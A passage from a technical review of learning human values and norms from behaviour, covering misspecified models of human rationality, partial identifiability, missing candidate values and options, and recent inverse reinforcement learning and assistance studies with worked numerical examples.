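The fishing story shows why watching behaviour is not enough to learn a rule's purpose. Only John uses the new hook in every version, so a learner watching the others would see no difference between versions. The versions differ in how many people would like to use the hook and how many hooks the fish population can survive. To judge John as the participants did, the learner would have to know something about fish and find out what people want, either by asking them or by inferring it from their other choices.

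Most simulated worlds leave these things out or fix them in advance. In Oldenburg and Tan's apple world, every agent wanted apples, and the learner never considered what a norm was for. Yet it could have checked the purpose of some norms, such as the duty to clean the river, by simulating what would happen without them. Groups of learners invented a pointless rule against moving while facing east. A learner that simulated everyone ignoring this rule would have seen nothing go wrong, which would have given it a reason to doubt the rule.

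The same check would lead it to doubt the Awá's rules about arrows, even though people enforce them. Sanctions are better evidence than purpose of whether a community has a rule, though purpose better indicates where the rule should stop applying. People seem to use both, but researchers don't yet know how people learn the purpose of a rule like queueing, which hardly anyone explains.

NormGym cannot test this ability, because its arbitrary norms have no purpose that could justify an exception. Kwon and colleagues' water game would be a better starting point, since the queue is useful on some maps and pointless on others. But everyone in the game wants one bucket of water as soon as possible. A learner that knew this would start with the information about people's interests that is hardest to get in an office.

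## Errors in the assumed model of how people act

A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that she underestimated how long the work would take. A learner that assumes people plan well, apart from random slips, can't reach that conclusion, so it may infer that she wanted to lose sleep over a deadline and then miss it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives this example and adds that assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. A learner that assumed she had a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

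The student's behaviour is the same in each case, and only the behavioural model differs. The accuracy the model needs depends partly on how much the behaviour reveals when the model is exactly right.

### Different values, same behaviour

Even with a perfect behavioural model, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour (partial identifiability). *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists the changes to a reward function that never alter which of two policies is better.

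Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Someone who values the lift at 10 and loses 1 per step ranks all routes in the same order as someone who values it at 20 and loses 2 per step.

Redistribution over next states changes the values of an action's possible results but keeps their average the same. Suppose pressing the call button brings the left lift 80 per cent of the time and the right lift 20 per cent. One person values either lift at 1. Another values the left lift at 1.25 and the right lift at 0. Both gain 1 on average from pressing the button.

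Potential shaping works like a loan. It gives each state a number, its potential Φ, and adds to the reward for moving from state s to state s′

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose an armchair in the lobby has a potential of 100, everywhere else has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.95. Sitting down then earns an extra 95, each further step spent in the chair costs 5, and getting up costs 100. For somebody whose discount factor is 0.95, these amounts cancel out. If they sit down and get up again at the next step, they gain 95 and lose 0.95 × 100 = 95. If they stay for ever, they lose 5 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 100 in total, which is the same as the cost of getting up at once. The extra term therefore has no effect on whether they sit down or how long they stay.

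Redistribution and shaping are also the only changes to a reward function that leave Boltzmann-rational behaviour the same. If people really are Boltzmann-rational and the learner knows β, the discount factor and how the world works, all the reward functions that fit their behaviour rank policies in the same way, so the learner can safely pick any of them as long as the environment stays the same. For example, if the right lift starts to arrive half the time, the person who wants only the left lift gains 0.625 from the button instead of 1, while the person who likes both still gains 1. Watching people in several environments reduces this kind of ambiguity, according to earlier work cited in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

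### Why simplicity can't separate values from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a designer cannot avoid choosing a behavioural model by having the learner infer people's values and their way of planning together, with a preference for the simplest combination that fits their behaviour. They argue that this fails even if the learner knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

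They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is any procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. Whatever somebody does, these three descriptions fit it perfectly:

- They want nothing, and would act this way whatever they wanted.
- They want, at every moment, exactly what they are doing, and they always choose it.
- They hate, at every moment, exactly what they are doing, and they always make the worst choice.

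Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so any description that fits must be at least about as long as a description of the behaviour itself. The three absurd descriptions add only a line or two of code to that minimum. A realistic description adds far more because it has to specify the size of each of a person's biases. For example, an irrelevant number can influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd descriptions.

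We also can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior. The lobby walker's behavior fits someone who dislikes the patch and plans well, but it equally fits someone who loves stepping on it and plans as badly as possible. These explanations are almost equally simple because they differ by only two minus signs, one in front of the reward function and one in the planner.

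The claim that realistic descriptions are long is supported by examples rather than proof, and the length of any program depends on the programming language. The point about opposites is harder to dispute, since it requires only a language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length.

People nevertheless often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. Inverse planning includes assumptions of this kind. For instance, Baker and colleagues' models assumed that the alien was trying to reach its goal, and excluded the possibility that it was trying to avoid the goal and failing. This assumption works well in an account of how people judge others, but a designer has to supply it and can't expect data to correct it.

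### Small errors with large effects

A model that assumes people try to get what they want must still specify how they do it. Skalse and Abate asked how wrong those details can be before the inferred values become badly wrong. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently the functions rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and close to 0.5 for most pairs.

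Skalse and Abate proved a general theorem about which mistakes about how people act a Boltzmann learner can tolerate. The learner is safe only if people with any given values behave exactly as Boltzmann-rational people with slightly different values would. The theorem covers every possible mistake but is hard to apply, so they also examined particular mistakes.

The discount factor is one of the most sensitive assumptions. Suppose the learner assumes that people discount at 0.95 when they really discount at 0.99. It treats reward functions with and without the armchair loan as equivalent, so people's behaviour gives it no reason to prefer either. At a discount factor of 0.99, losing 5 at every step forever adds up to 500, while getting up still loses only 100, so staying in the chair is 400 worse than leaving it. An assistant that acted on the version with the loan would try to get people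 out of a chair they were happy in.

A smaller mismatch doesn't solve the problem. If people discount at 0.951, staying is only about 2 worse than leaving, but a potential of 20,000 instead of 100 would bring the difference back to about 400. Skalse and Abate proved that if the two discount factors differ at all, the learner cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, because two people with almost opposite values can then behave identically. The learner has to give the same answer for both, and that answer must be at least about 0.5 away from one person's values.

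Mistakes about how the world works have the same effect. Skalse and Abate's example is a grid whose floor may be slippery, in which case a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. Suppose Ana values each of these results at 1, while Ben values going straight right at −1 and each diagonal at 2, and both have the opposite values for steps to the left. A step to the right on a slippery floor is worth 1 on average to both of them, so they both go right. On a dry floor, Ana would go right and Ben would go left. If they believe the floor is slippery and the learner believes it is dry, the learner can't tell from their behaviour which of them it is watching.

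Another theorem concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. A person who values the lift 0.01 more than the stairs turns towards it 50.25 per cent of the time when β is 1, and a person with the opposite preference does so 49.75 per cent of the time. A learner would need tens of thousands of turns to tell the two people apart, and a slight inaccuracy in its model could reverse its answer. The theorem covers every behavioural model in which a small change in values produces a small change in behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality. The mistake does little harm in this example, since a person who is nearly indifferent loses only 0.01 by ending up at the stairs. It could do more harm to a careless person with strong preferences, who can produce the same nearly random turns.

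A wrong β, by contrast, does not change the ranking. A learner that assumes twice the true β will infer rewards half as large, and halving every reward doesn't change any choice. This holds only if the learner can rescale rewards. The observer in the corridor example couldn't, because they already knew how much each turn was worth.

### How much the worst case matters

These theorems concern guarantees for every reward function in a set. A single troublesome pair can break such a guarantee, even if the learner would do well with nearly all the others. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that a smaller set might avoid the problem if it excluded those pairs and still contained the true reward function.

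Models of human moral learning use much smaller sets. Baker and colleagues allowed a few marked goals and a fixed penalty per step, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulated learner had six principles. Neither set includes a bonus for sitting down that is cancelled by an equal penalty for getting up.

The patch in the lobby shows how much this helps. The only unknown there is the penalty for stepping on it. If a walker with a discount factor of 0.9 goes round the patch, the penalty must be more than 1.54. A learner that assumed a discount factor of 0.91 would conclude that the penalty is more than 1.42, and one that assumed 0.95 would conclude that it is more than 0.88. The error grows gradually as the mismatch increases. Only limiting the size of rewards would not achieve this, because Skalse and Abate's measure ignores scale and the set would still contain scaled-down copies of the troublesome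 pairs.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion under extra conditions. They too proved a worst-case result, for actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. In such cases there is always a possible demonstrator (the person or program the learner watches) who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but leads the learner to infer a very wrong reward. However, they constructed this demonstrator by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions the learner happened to see, and real people are unlikely to deviate from a model in that way.

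Hong and colleagues then proved that the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model, provided two conditions hold. Exactly one reward function must fit the data best, and the probabilities of people's actions must be strongly log-concave in the reward's parameters. Roughly, the second condition means that an action that becomes less attractive as some reward grows must not become attractive again as that reward grows further. For example, people who prefer chocolate to vanilla don't switch to vanilla when the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, so designers can't assume it holds.

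The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. If a person and the learner's model differ only in their discount factors, Hong and colleagues' limit on the difference in behaviour is

2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference between the factors ÷ ((1 − one factor) × (1 − the other))

With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and factors of 0.95 and 0.99, the limit is 640. On the same scale, always choosing one of the four actions differs from choosing at random by only 1.4. Factors as close as 0.95 and 0.951 still give a limit of 3.3.

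Their experiments were more encouraging than the formula. In small grids, a learner inferred how much simulated people valued a goal when those people underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. When their behaviour differed only slightly from what the learner assumed, the error in the inferred value was also small. The researchers also recorded ten people landing a simulated spacecraft, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true human pilot. The learner estimated the landing pad's location more accurately as its assumed model of the pilot was moved from near-perfect towards this imitation.

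In each of these tests the learner had only one number to infer, so shaping could not mislead it. Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' use of numerical distance between rewards to measure error, because rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but lead to opposite choices. The objection matters less when the learner infers the position of a landing pad, because a small numerical error means the inferred position is only slightly off. Skalse and Abate also point out that in most real problems several reward functions fit the data equally well, which violates the first of Hong and colleagues' conditions.

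### Modelling people's biases

A perfect planner walks around the patch whether the penalty is 2 or 200, so their route reveals little about how strongly they dislike it. A Boltzmann-rational walker with a β of 1 walks around it 59 per cent of the time if the penalty is 2 and almost always if it is 200, so how often they cross the patch shows how strongly they dislike it.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that many biases can be informative in this way. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 small random worlds. For seven of the eight, there was at least one strength of the bias at which a learner with the correct model inferred more than it could from a perfect planner. (The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.)

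In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whichever function they had. The learner typically assigned their true reward function a probability of 25 per cent, no better than chance. For drivers who planned only three steps ahead, it typically assigned 50 per cent, because those who cared most about speed tried to overtake by going off the road.

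The benefit depends on having the right model. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality when people had other biases could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because they have not noticed a larger one further away. The Boltzmann learner infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them.

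Approximate models were often good enough, though. Learners that knew the kind of bias but not its strength, or that confused two forms of short-sightedness, usually did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This can be reconciled with Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount factors because Chan and colleagues' random worlds had only 64 candidate reward functions. Only three of the ten states carried reward, each with four possible values, which left almost no room for reward shaping.

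The learner might also discover people's biases from data. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to plan as a person does, predicting the person's behaviour from a map and a reward function. They then kept the network fixed and, on a new map, adjusted the reward function until the predicted behaviour matched what the person did.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules this out unless the learner has further information. Shah and colleagues therefore either gave the learner the person's goals on some of the maps or built in the assumption that the person planned nearly optimally. Both versions also assumed that the person planned the same way on every map, which is plausible for variations of one task but less so for different tasks.

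Some of the simulated people underestimated the danger of slipping, and some gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but this gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network that planned only approximately. The networks date from 2019, so the loss is weak evidence about what learners could do today. Better networks would still need the extra information, because the impossibility result applies however well the learner plans.

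### Watching several people

Two studies from 2026 narrow the ambiguity by using several demonstrators. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) addresses whether somebody acts for their own benefit or for another person's. As in the model of the considerate walker, an agent maximises its own reward plus the average reward of the others in its group, with that average multiplied by a weight, here called the agent's altruism.

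Suppose Ann moves boxes when she works with Ben, who gains 2 from each box, and her behaviour shows that moving one is worth 1 to her overall. She may enjoy the work and not care about Ben (1 + 0 × 2), care only about Ben (0 + 0.5 × 2), or dislike the work but care about him a lot (−1 + 1 × 2). If she then works with Cara, who gains 4 from each box, and moving one is now worth 2 to her, only the second explanation still fits (0 + 0.5 × 4).

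Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that this works in general. If the learner sees each agent in two groups, and the agents behave differently enough between the groups, it can work out each agent's altruism exactly and that agent's own rewards up to a constant. Adding one agent is enough to form the necessary groups.

The researchers tested the idea in a simulated kitchen with three slightly spiteful chefs, two of whom worked each shift. The learner inferred what each chef wanted, and they used these inferences to build an artificial partner with any chosen level of altruism. The table shows the errors, on a scale where random guessing would score 1. Every method had the same total number of demonstrations.

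| Method | Chefs' altruism | Chefs' own rewards | Benefit to the chef working with the artificial partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, all three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| New method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Earlier method, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

With the earlier method, making the artificial partner more altruistic did not help the chef beside it and sometimes made things worse, because the partner pursued things the chef did not want. The new method also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that agents know what the others in their group want and that they are equally altruistic towards everybody. The simulated society in which agents favoured relatives and members of their own group would violate the assumption of equal altruism.

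In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption of Boltzmann rationality. Their learner needs only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. It keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit, so adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues proved that the learner can recover suitable rewards even if no demonstrator comes close to the best behaviour, provided that the demonstrators' different strengths cover enough of the problem.

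They tested this in a grid of 400 cells with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew about only one shortcut. They measured how much the truly best behaviour lost under the inferred reward function, so 0 would be perfect. The loss fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. For a standard method based on Boltzmann rationality, it hardly fell, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method gave high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did most often, which was usually walking past a shortcut.

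A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and the learner had to score a correct solution above one with a mistake. It did so 64 per cent of the time after learning from one demonstrator and 75 per cent after learning from all five. The standard method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than chance.

The limit on each demonstrator's shortfall rules out the opposite of a person's values, because the person's behavior would fall far short of those opposite values. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that data alone can't rule them out. But the designer has to know the limit. If it is too strict, the learner discards the true reward function, and if it is too loose, many wrong ones remain. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results. For a moral question,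 such as how far people fall short of their own standards of honesty, it is hard to see what the designer would check the results against.

### Why simulations hide the problem

In most simulated environments, researchers write both the learner and the demonstrator, and they use the same behavioural model for both. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulated society and Bajgar and colleagues' video-game player are examples. Villin and Dimitrakakis's chefs followed an equilibrium version of Boltzmann rationality. The new method doesn't require people to follow this model exactly, but it scores reward functions by how closely they do.

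When the demonstrator matches the model, the remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless. A good result then shows that the algorithm works, but not that the model describes people. Testing on a larger grid with more candidate rewards would not reveal whether it does, so progress on larger problems is not evidence of progress with real people. Skalse and Abate cite a study that found detectable differences between human data and data generated with the standard models.

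Researchers still have a good reason to simulate people. Chan and colleagues point out that measuring the accuracy of an inferred reward function requires knowing the true one. People's own reports of what they want may also be biased, and interpreting them would require a model of those biases. Experimenters also can't choose which biases a human participant has.

One partial solution is to simulate people who violate the learner's assumptions, as Chan and colleagues and Hong and colleagues did, although this tests only the biases that researchers have thought of. Another is to give real people a goal, such as reaching a landing pad or, in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzles, collecting a coloured gem. The experimenter then knows which goal the learner should infer, and the mistakes are ones that people actually make. But an experimenter can't assign how much somebody cares about a colleague,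 or how wrong they think it is to jump a queue.

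## When the right value is not among the candidates

A short list of candidate values keeps a learner from considering strange explanations, such as a bonus for sitting down that is cancelled by an equal penalty for getting up, but it may also omit the right value. Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another, so a learner without the right one grows more confident, as evidence accumulates, in whichever wrong candidate predicts that evidence best.

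Suppose the office has a carpet that nobody may walk on in boots. People in boots always go round it, and everybody else walks on it half the time. The newcomer notes only whether each person walks on the carpet, and considers two explanations. The first is that the norm is "nobody walks on the carpet" and 5 per cent of people break it. The second is that there is no norm and half of all people walk on the carpet. Each person who goes round therefore favours the first explanation by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9, and each person who walks across favours the second by a factor of 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10.

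If 60 per cent of people wear boots, 40 of the first 200 people walk across and 160 go round. The odds then favour "nobody walks on the carpet" by 1.9¹⁶⁰ ÷ 10⁴⁰, or about 40,000 to 1. If 50 per cent wear boots, 50 people walk across, and the odds favour "no norm" by about 150 million to 1.

| People observed | 60% wear boots: odds for "nobody walks on it" | 50% wear boots: odds for "no norm" |
|---|---|---|
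| 20 | 3 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 100 | 200 to 1 | 12,000 to 1 |
| 200 | 40,000 to 1 | 150 million to 1 |
| 1,000 | 10²³ to 1 | 10⁴¹ to 1 |

The real norm is the same in both columns, but the newcomer's conclusion changes when the share of people in boots passes about 56 per cent, which could happen because of the weather. The two errors also do different harm. A newcomer who believes the first explanation makes pointless detours in ordinary shoes, while one who believes the second walks across the carpet in boots.

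Adding the right candidate would have fixed this quickly. Suppose the newcomer also notes people's footwear, and initially considers "no boots on the carpet" a million times less likely than "no norm". If this rule also allows for 5 per cent of violations, each person in boots who walks round the carpet favours it by a factor of 1.9, so 22 of them are enough to make up for the low prior. Leaving the rule off the list gives it a prior of zero, which no number of observations can raise.

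### Noticing that nothing fits

The newcomer could have noticed that neither explanation fit. "Nobody walks on the carpet" predicts 10 crossings in 200, "no norm" predicts 100, and there were 40. The newcomer could, for example, add a vague third candidate, "people cross at some unknown rate", which treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After 200 people, the evidence favours this candidate over "nobody walks on the carpet" by about 100 billion to 1. The newcomer then knows that both original explanations are poor, but still doesn't know that boots have anything to do with it.

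In a Boltzmann-rational model, a low β can be a similar warning sign. Baker and colleagues' model with one fixed goal needed a low β because it had to treat detours as mistakes. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this as a test. Its robot infers β together with the person's values instead of assuming it. If β is low for every candidate, the robot concludes that none of them explains what the person is doing.

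The robot was an arm that carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. It could represent three concerns: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and staying away from the laptop. It considered 19 ways of weighting them and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people then guided the arm by hand. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weighting and a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a concern the robot could not represent, it spread probability over all 19 weightings and favoured the lowest values of β.

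The test failed when a concern missing from the list resembled one on it. From a different starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes also happened to keep the cup clear of the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that they cared about the laptop. The newcomer could make the same mistake if everyone in boots were a contractor and the list included "contractors may not walk on the carpet". That rule would fit every observation, so nothing would seem wrong until an employee came in wearing boots or a contractor wearing shoes.

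The method could also wrongly indicate that a value was missing. The robot's formula for staying close to the table added up the distance along the whole path, so the best path dropped to the table at once. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which made a single demonstration look careless even though the right value was among the candidates. Pooling all 12 demonstrations solved the problem here, but Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't generally distinguish a missing value from a wrong behavioural model.

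They also developed a faster version for people who correct the arm by pushing it as it moves. The robot works out how the push changed each concern it knows about, finds the smallest push that would have had the same effect, and calculates

confidence = k ÷ (2λ × (size of the actual push² − size of the smallest push²))

where k is the number of joints, here 7, and λ is how much people mind the effort. Somebody who wants the cup nearer the table pushes almost straight down. With λ at 1, a push with a squared size of 10 where 9 would have been enough gives a confidence of 3.5. Somebody who is turning a tilted cup upright may also bring it a little nearer the table, but a much gentler push could have done that. If a squared size of 2 would have been enough, the confidence is only 0.44, and the robot mostly ignores the push.

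Another 12 people supplied single pushes, which the researchers used to calibrate the method, and a final 12 corrected the robot while it was learning. Estimating confidence made no significant difference when the robot could represent what these people were correcting. When it could not, estimating confidence brought the robot significantly closer to the behaviour they had been asked to teach, and they reported less unwanted learning, though they did not rate the robot significantly better at understanding the task.

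The robot improved by learning less from corrections that its candidate values could not explain, but it never learned the missing concern. That is acceptable when the robot is handling a cup, but a machine that ignores every objection it can't explain will ignore the ones that could show what is missing from its candidates. For tasks that a person and a robot share, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot stop and ask the person.

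### Options the person did not have

The likelihood compares what a person did with what else they could have done, so a learner needs a list of the person's options as well as a list of candidate values. An observer who didn't know that the way to the stairs was closed misread every turn towards the lift. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examined this kind of error systematically. In its example, a shop sells a cheap bag of peanuts in dull packaging and a smaller, more expensive bag in flashy packaging. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. If a robot assumes she saw both, it infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

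Suppose the robot thinks she is equally likely to prefer bargains or flashy packaging, and that either preference would make the bag it favors worth 2 more to her than the other. With β at 1, the purchase raises the robot's probability that she prefers flashy packaging from 0.50 to 0.88. The probability should have stayed at 0.50, because she saw only one bag.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated people in four grids of 400 cells containing lava and a goal. Each person chose the best route from one list, and the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from a different list. The researchers measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. Typically it lost nothing, because the error was too small to change the robot's behavior.

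The average loss was large, at 2.06, only when the best route was on the robot's list but not the person's and the person's list also had options missing from the robot's. The largest of these losses was 24.7. The average fell to 0.23 if the robot's list included all the person's options, and it was close to zero if the best route was on both lists.

The two errors are so harmful together because the person's choice can be the worst route on the robot's list. For example, a person who dislikes long walks and lava may know only two routes, both long and both through lava, and take the one with slightly less lava. A robot that knows that route and several shorter, safer ones wrongly infers that the person likes long walks and lava.

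Other errors about which options a person had cancel out on average. When the best option is on both the person's actual list and the list the learner assumes, and one list contains the whole of the other, the average loss over all such pairs of lists is zero, because for every pair where the mistake hurts, swapping the lists gives a pair where it helps by the same amount. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers who are unsure which options people had should assume they had many.

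This advice has limits, because the robot in the shop already assumed more options than the shopper had. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so walked through lava to get there. The robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a safe route that ended elsewhere, and it lost 0.67 as a result. All the people in these tests were simulated. They always chose the best option they knew of, and the researchers drew most of the lists of options at random, so the results show which errors are dangerous but not how often people's real options would lead to them.

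### Building rules from parts

A designer can give the learner a grammar, a set of parts and ways of combining them, instead of a list of rules. Suppose a rule has the form "nobody (of some kind) may do this (at some time) in this place". If the two conditions in brackets are optional, then 20 kinds of people, 10 times, 15 actions and 40 places, 85 parts in all, produce 138,600 rules. Oldenburg and Tan generated their 68 norms in a similar way, but fixed the list before learning began.

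A grammar usually comes with a prior that favours short rules. Suppose that adding a condition halves a rule's prior probability, and that the remaining half is divided equally among the 20 kinds of people the condition could name. "Nobody in boots may walk on the carpet" then starts out 40 times less probable than "nobody may walk on the carpet". Suppose also that "no norm" starts out as probable as the shorter rule. The newcomer watches 20 people. The 12 in boots all go round the carpet, and four of the other eight walk across it. Among these three candidates, the boots rule now has a probability of about 93 per cent. If it had not been a candidate, the same observations would have favoured "nobody may walk on the carpet" over "no norm" by 3 to 1.

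The learner still cannot learn rules that the grammar cannot express. If the designer did not include people in boots among the 20 kinds of people, a rule about boots is not among the candidates, however many other rules the learner can build. The designer's choice of parts also determines which rules are short, and so which ones the learner favors at the start. In an office where "visitor" is one part and "person in boots" takes three, the learner initially favors a rule about visitors only because of the designer's vocabulary.

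### Searching a space too large to list

A learner can't check every rule in a large grammar, or every possible reward function, but it can sample them. The standard method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from any candidate and proposes a small change, such as adding "in boots" or replacing the carpet with the stairs. The learner moves to the changed rule if it is more probable, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new rule's probability divided by the current rule's. In the example with 20 people, it would drop "in boots" about once in every 19 times it considered doing so. In the long run, it spends time on each rule in proportion to that rule's posterior probability, without listing them all.

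Ramachandran and Amir searched reward functions in this way. The number of steps needed tends to grow quickly with the number of unknown rewards. A sampler can also spend a long time around one good explanation without reaching a better one if the reward functions between them fit badly.

Variational inference is faster because it turns the search into an optimisation problem. The learner assumes the posterior has a convenient shape, such as a bell curve for each unknown with a measure of how the unknowns vary together, and adjusts that shape to match the true posterior as closely as possible. Bajgar and colleagues used variational inference in their August 2026 method, which learned Pong and Space Invaders from pixels. The method searches over the long-run values of actions rather than the rewards themselves.

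They checked the approximation against a slow but accurate sampler in 100 random grids of 64 cells. The learner saw five walks of five steps each. The new method's 90 per cent intervals contained a cell's true reward 90 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the sampler's and 52 per cent for those of an earlier variational method. On a scale where acting at random scores 0 and perfect behaviour scores 100, a policy based on the new method's average reward scored 71, and one based on the sampler's scored 75.

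The approximation was worse at the extremes. Bajgar and colleagues also looked for cautious policies, which should do well even in the worst tenth of cases consistent with the evidence. In those cases, the policy found with the new method scored 50, and the one found with the sampler scored 62. This matters for value learning because the worst cases are often what a designer most wants to avoid.

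A learner that estimates its own uncertainty can also request more useful demonstrations. In the grids, the method chose where the next demonstration should begin, and it learned almost as much from its choices as the sampler did. In a simulated Moon landing, it did much better choosing this way than choosing at random.

The demonstrators in these tests were again simulated, and those in the grids behaved as the method assumed. The researchers drew each cell's own reward from a bell curve. The ranges were accurate under these conditions, where the true reward was among the candidates. If the true reward depended on the walker's boots as well as the cell, a learner that recorded only the cell could report a narrow range around a wrong number.

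### A goal space with 400 digits

The largest goal space tested with real people comes from the video game Minecraft. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. The paper treats this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a reward function but only the person knows it at the start. Earlier studies of such games had fewer than 20 possible goals. This one had more than 10⁴⁰⁰, because a goal could be any arrangement of ten types of block in a small space.

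The assistant handles this number of houses by predicting the type of block in each position instead of treating each house as a separate hypothesis. A neural network makes these predictions from everything the two players have done so far, and also predicts the person's next action. The assistant then simulates possible moves and chooses those that should bring the building closest to the predicted house. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

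A simulated player needed 245 actions to build the house alone and 179 with the assistant, which built 26 per cent of it. An assistant trained by a standard trial-and-error method, which had to learn prediction and action together, contributed almost nothing, apparently because most of its early guesses were wrong and it learned to leave the blocks alone.

The researchers recruited 16 people, who each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. People needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. On average, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. When a participant removed one block from a wall that was too high, the new assistant often removed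 the other excess blocks.

The assistant could do this because its prior came from a collection of houses that other players had built. From thousands of training games with these houses, the network learned to predict walls of even height and symmetrical roofs. The houses in the study were not in its training data, but they came from the same collection. The result is strong evidence that a good prior makes a huge space manageable, but it doesn't show how the assistant would perform with a player who wanted to build a ship.

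Even 10⁴⁰⁰ goals leave out preferences about how the building gets built. Each goal is a finished arrangement of blocks, and the reward depends only on how close the building is to it. A player might want to build the roof herself, or to go slowly and enjoy it, but no goal represents either preference. The assistant would treat her pauses as a chance to help.

Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the choice of behavioural model mattered. Before the main study, they recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared several models of their behaviour. A model close to Boltzmann rationality predicted their actions very badly and finished 99 per cent of a house in ten minutes, whereas real people finished 80 per cent. A model that imitated people predicted their actions best but finished only 41 per cent, because its small errors accumulated. A mixture of imitation and planning predicted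 them almost as well and finished 75 per cent, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant. When paired with other simulated players, assistants trained with the near-optimal models generally did worst.

### Candidates from a language model

Nobody has a collection of norms as tidy as that collection of houses. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want and do, and several researchers use them to generate hypotheses, then compare the hypotheses using a Bayesian calculation.

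*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies this to questions about what characters in a story believe or want. In one story, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her noticing, and she starts arranging them. A language model lists a few things she may have seen, believed and wanted. It also estimates how likely each belief is given what she saw, and how likely each action is given what she believed and wanted. The method then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule to answer the question.

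The method also decides which mental states to include. It starts with a small model and adds to it until the model's score is high enough:

score = −(uncertainty about the answer) − α × (number of mental states in the model)

The method measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when the answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. The florist's story initially gave a probability of 50 per cent, for a score of −0.733. This was below the threshold of −0.693, so the method added the florist's actions and goals.

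On five sets of test questions, the method answered 81 per cent correctly. The language model it used, GPT-4o, scored 63 per cent by itself, and a version in which people had specified the mental states for each test scored 83 per cent. Generating the hypotheses automatically therefore lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. The tests used written and recorded scenarios with known answers, and no real people took part, so they don't show whether the method would understand someone who was present.

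The score's weakness is that it rewards certainty rather than a good fit. In the carpet example, the odds are 40,000 to 1, so the newcomer's uncertainty is about 0.0003 and the method would accept "nobody walks on the carpet" without looking for anything else. Zhang and colleagues list a related limitation of the method, which sometimes leaves out a mental state because it doesn't recognise that the state is relevant.

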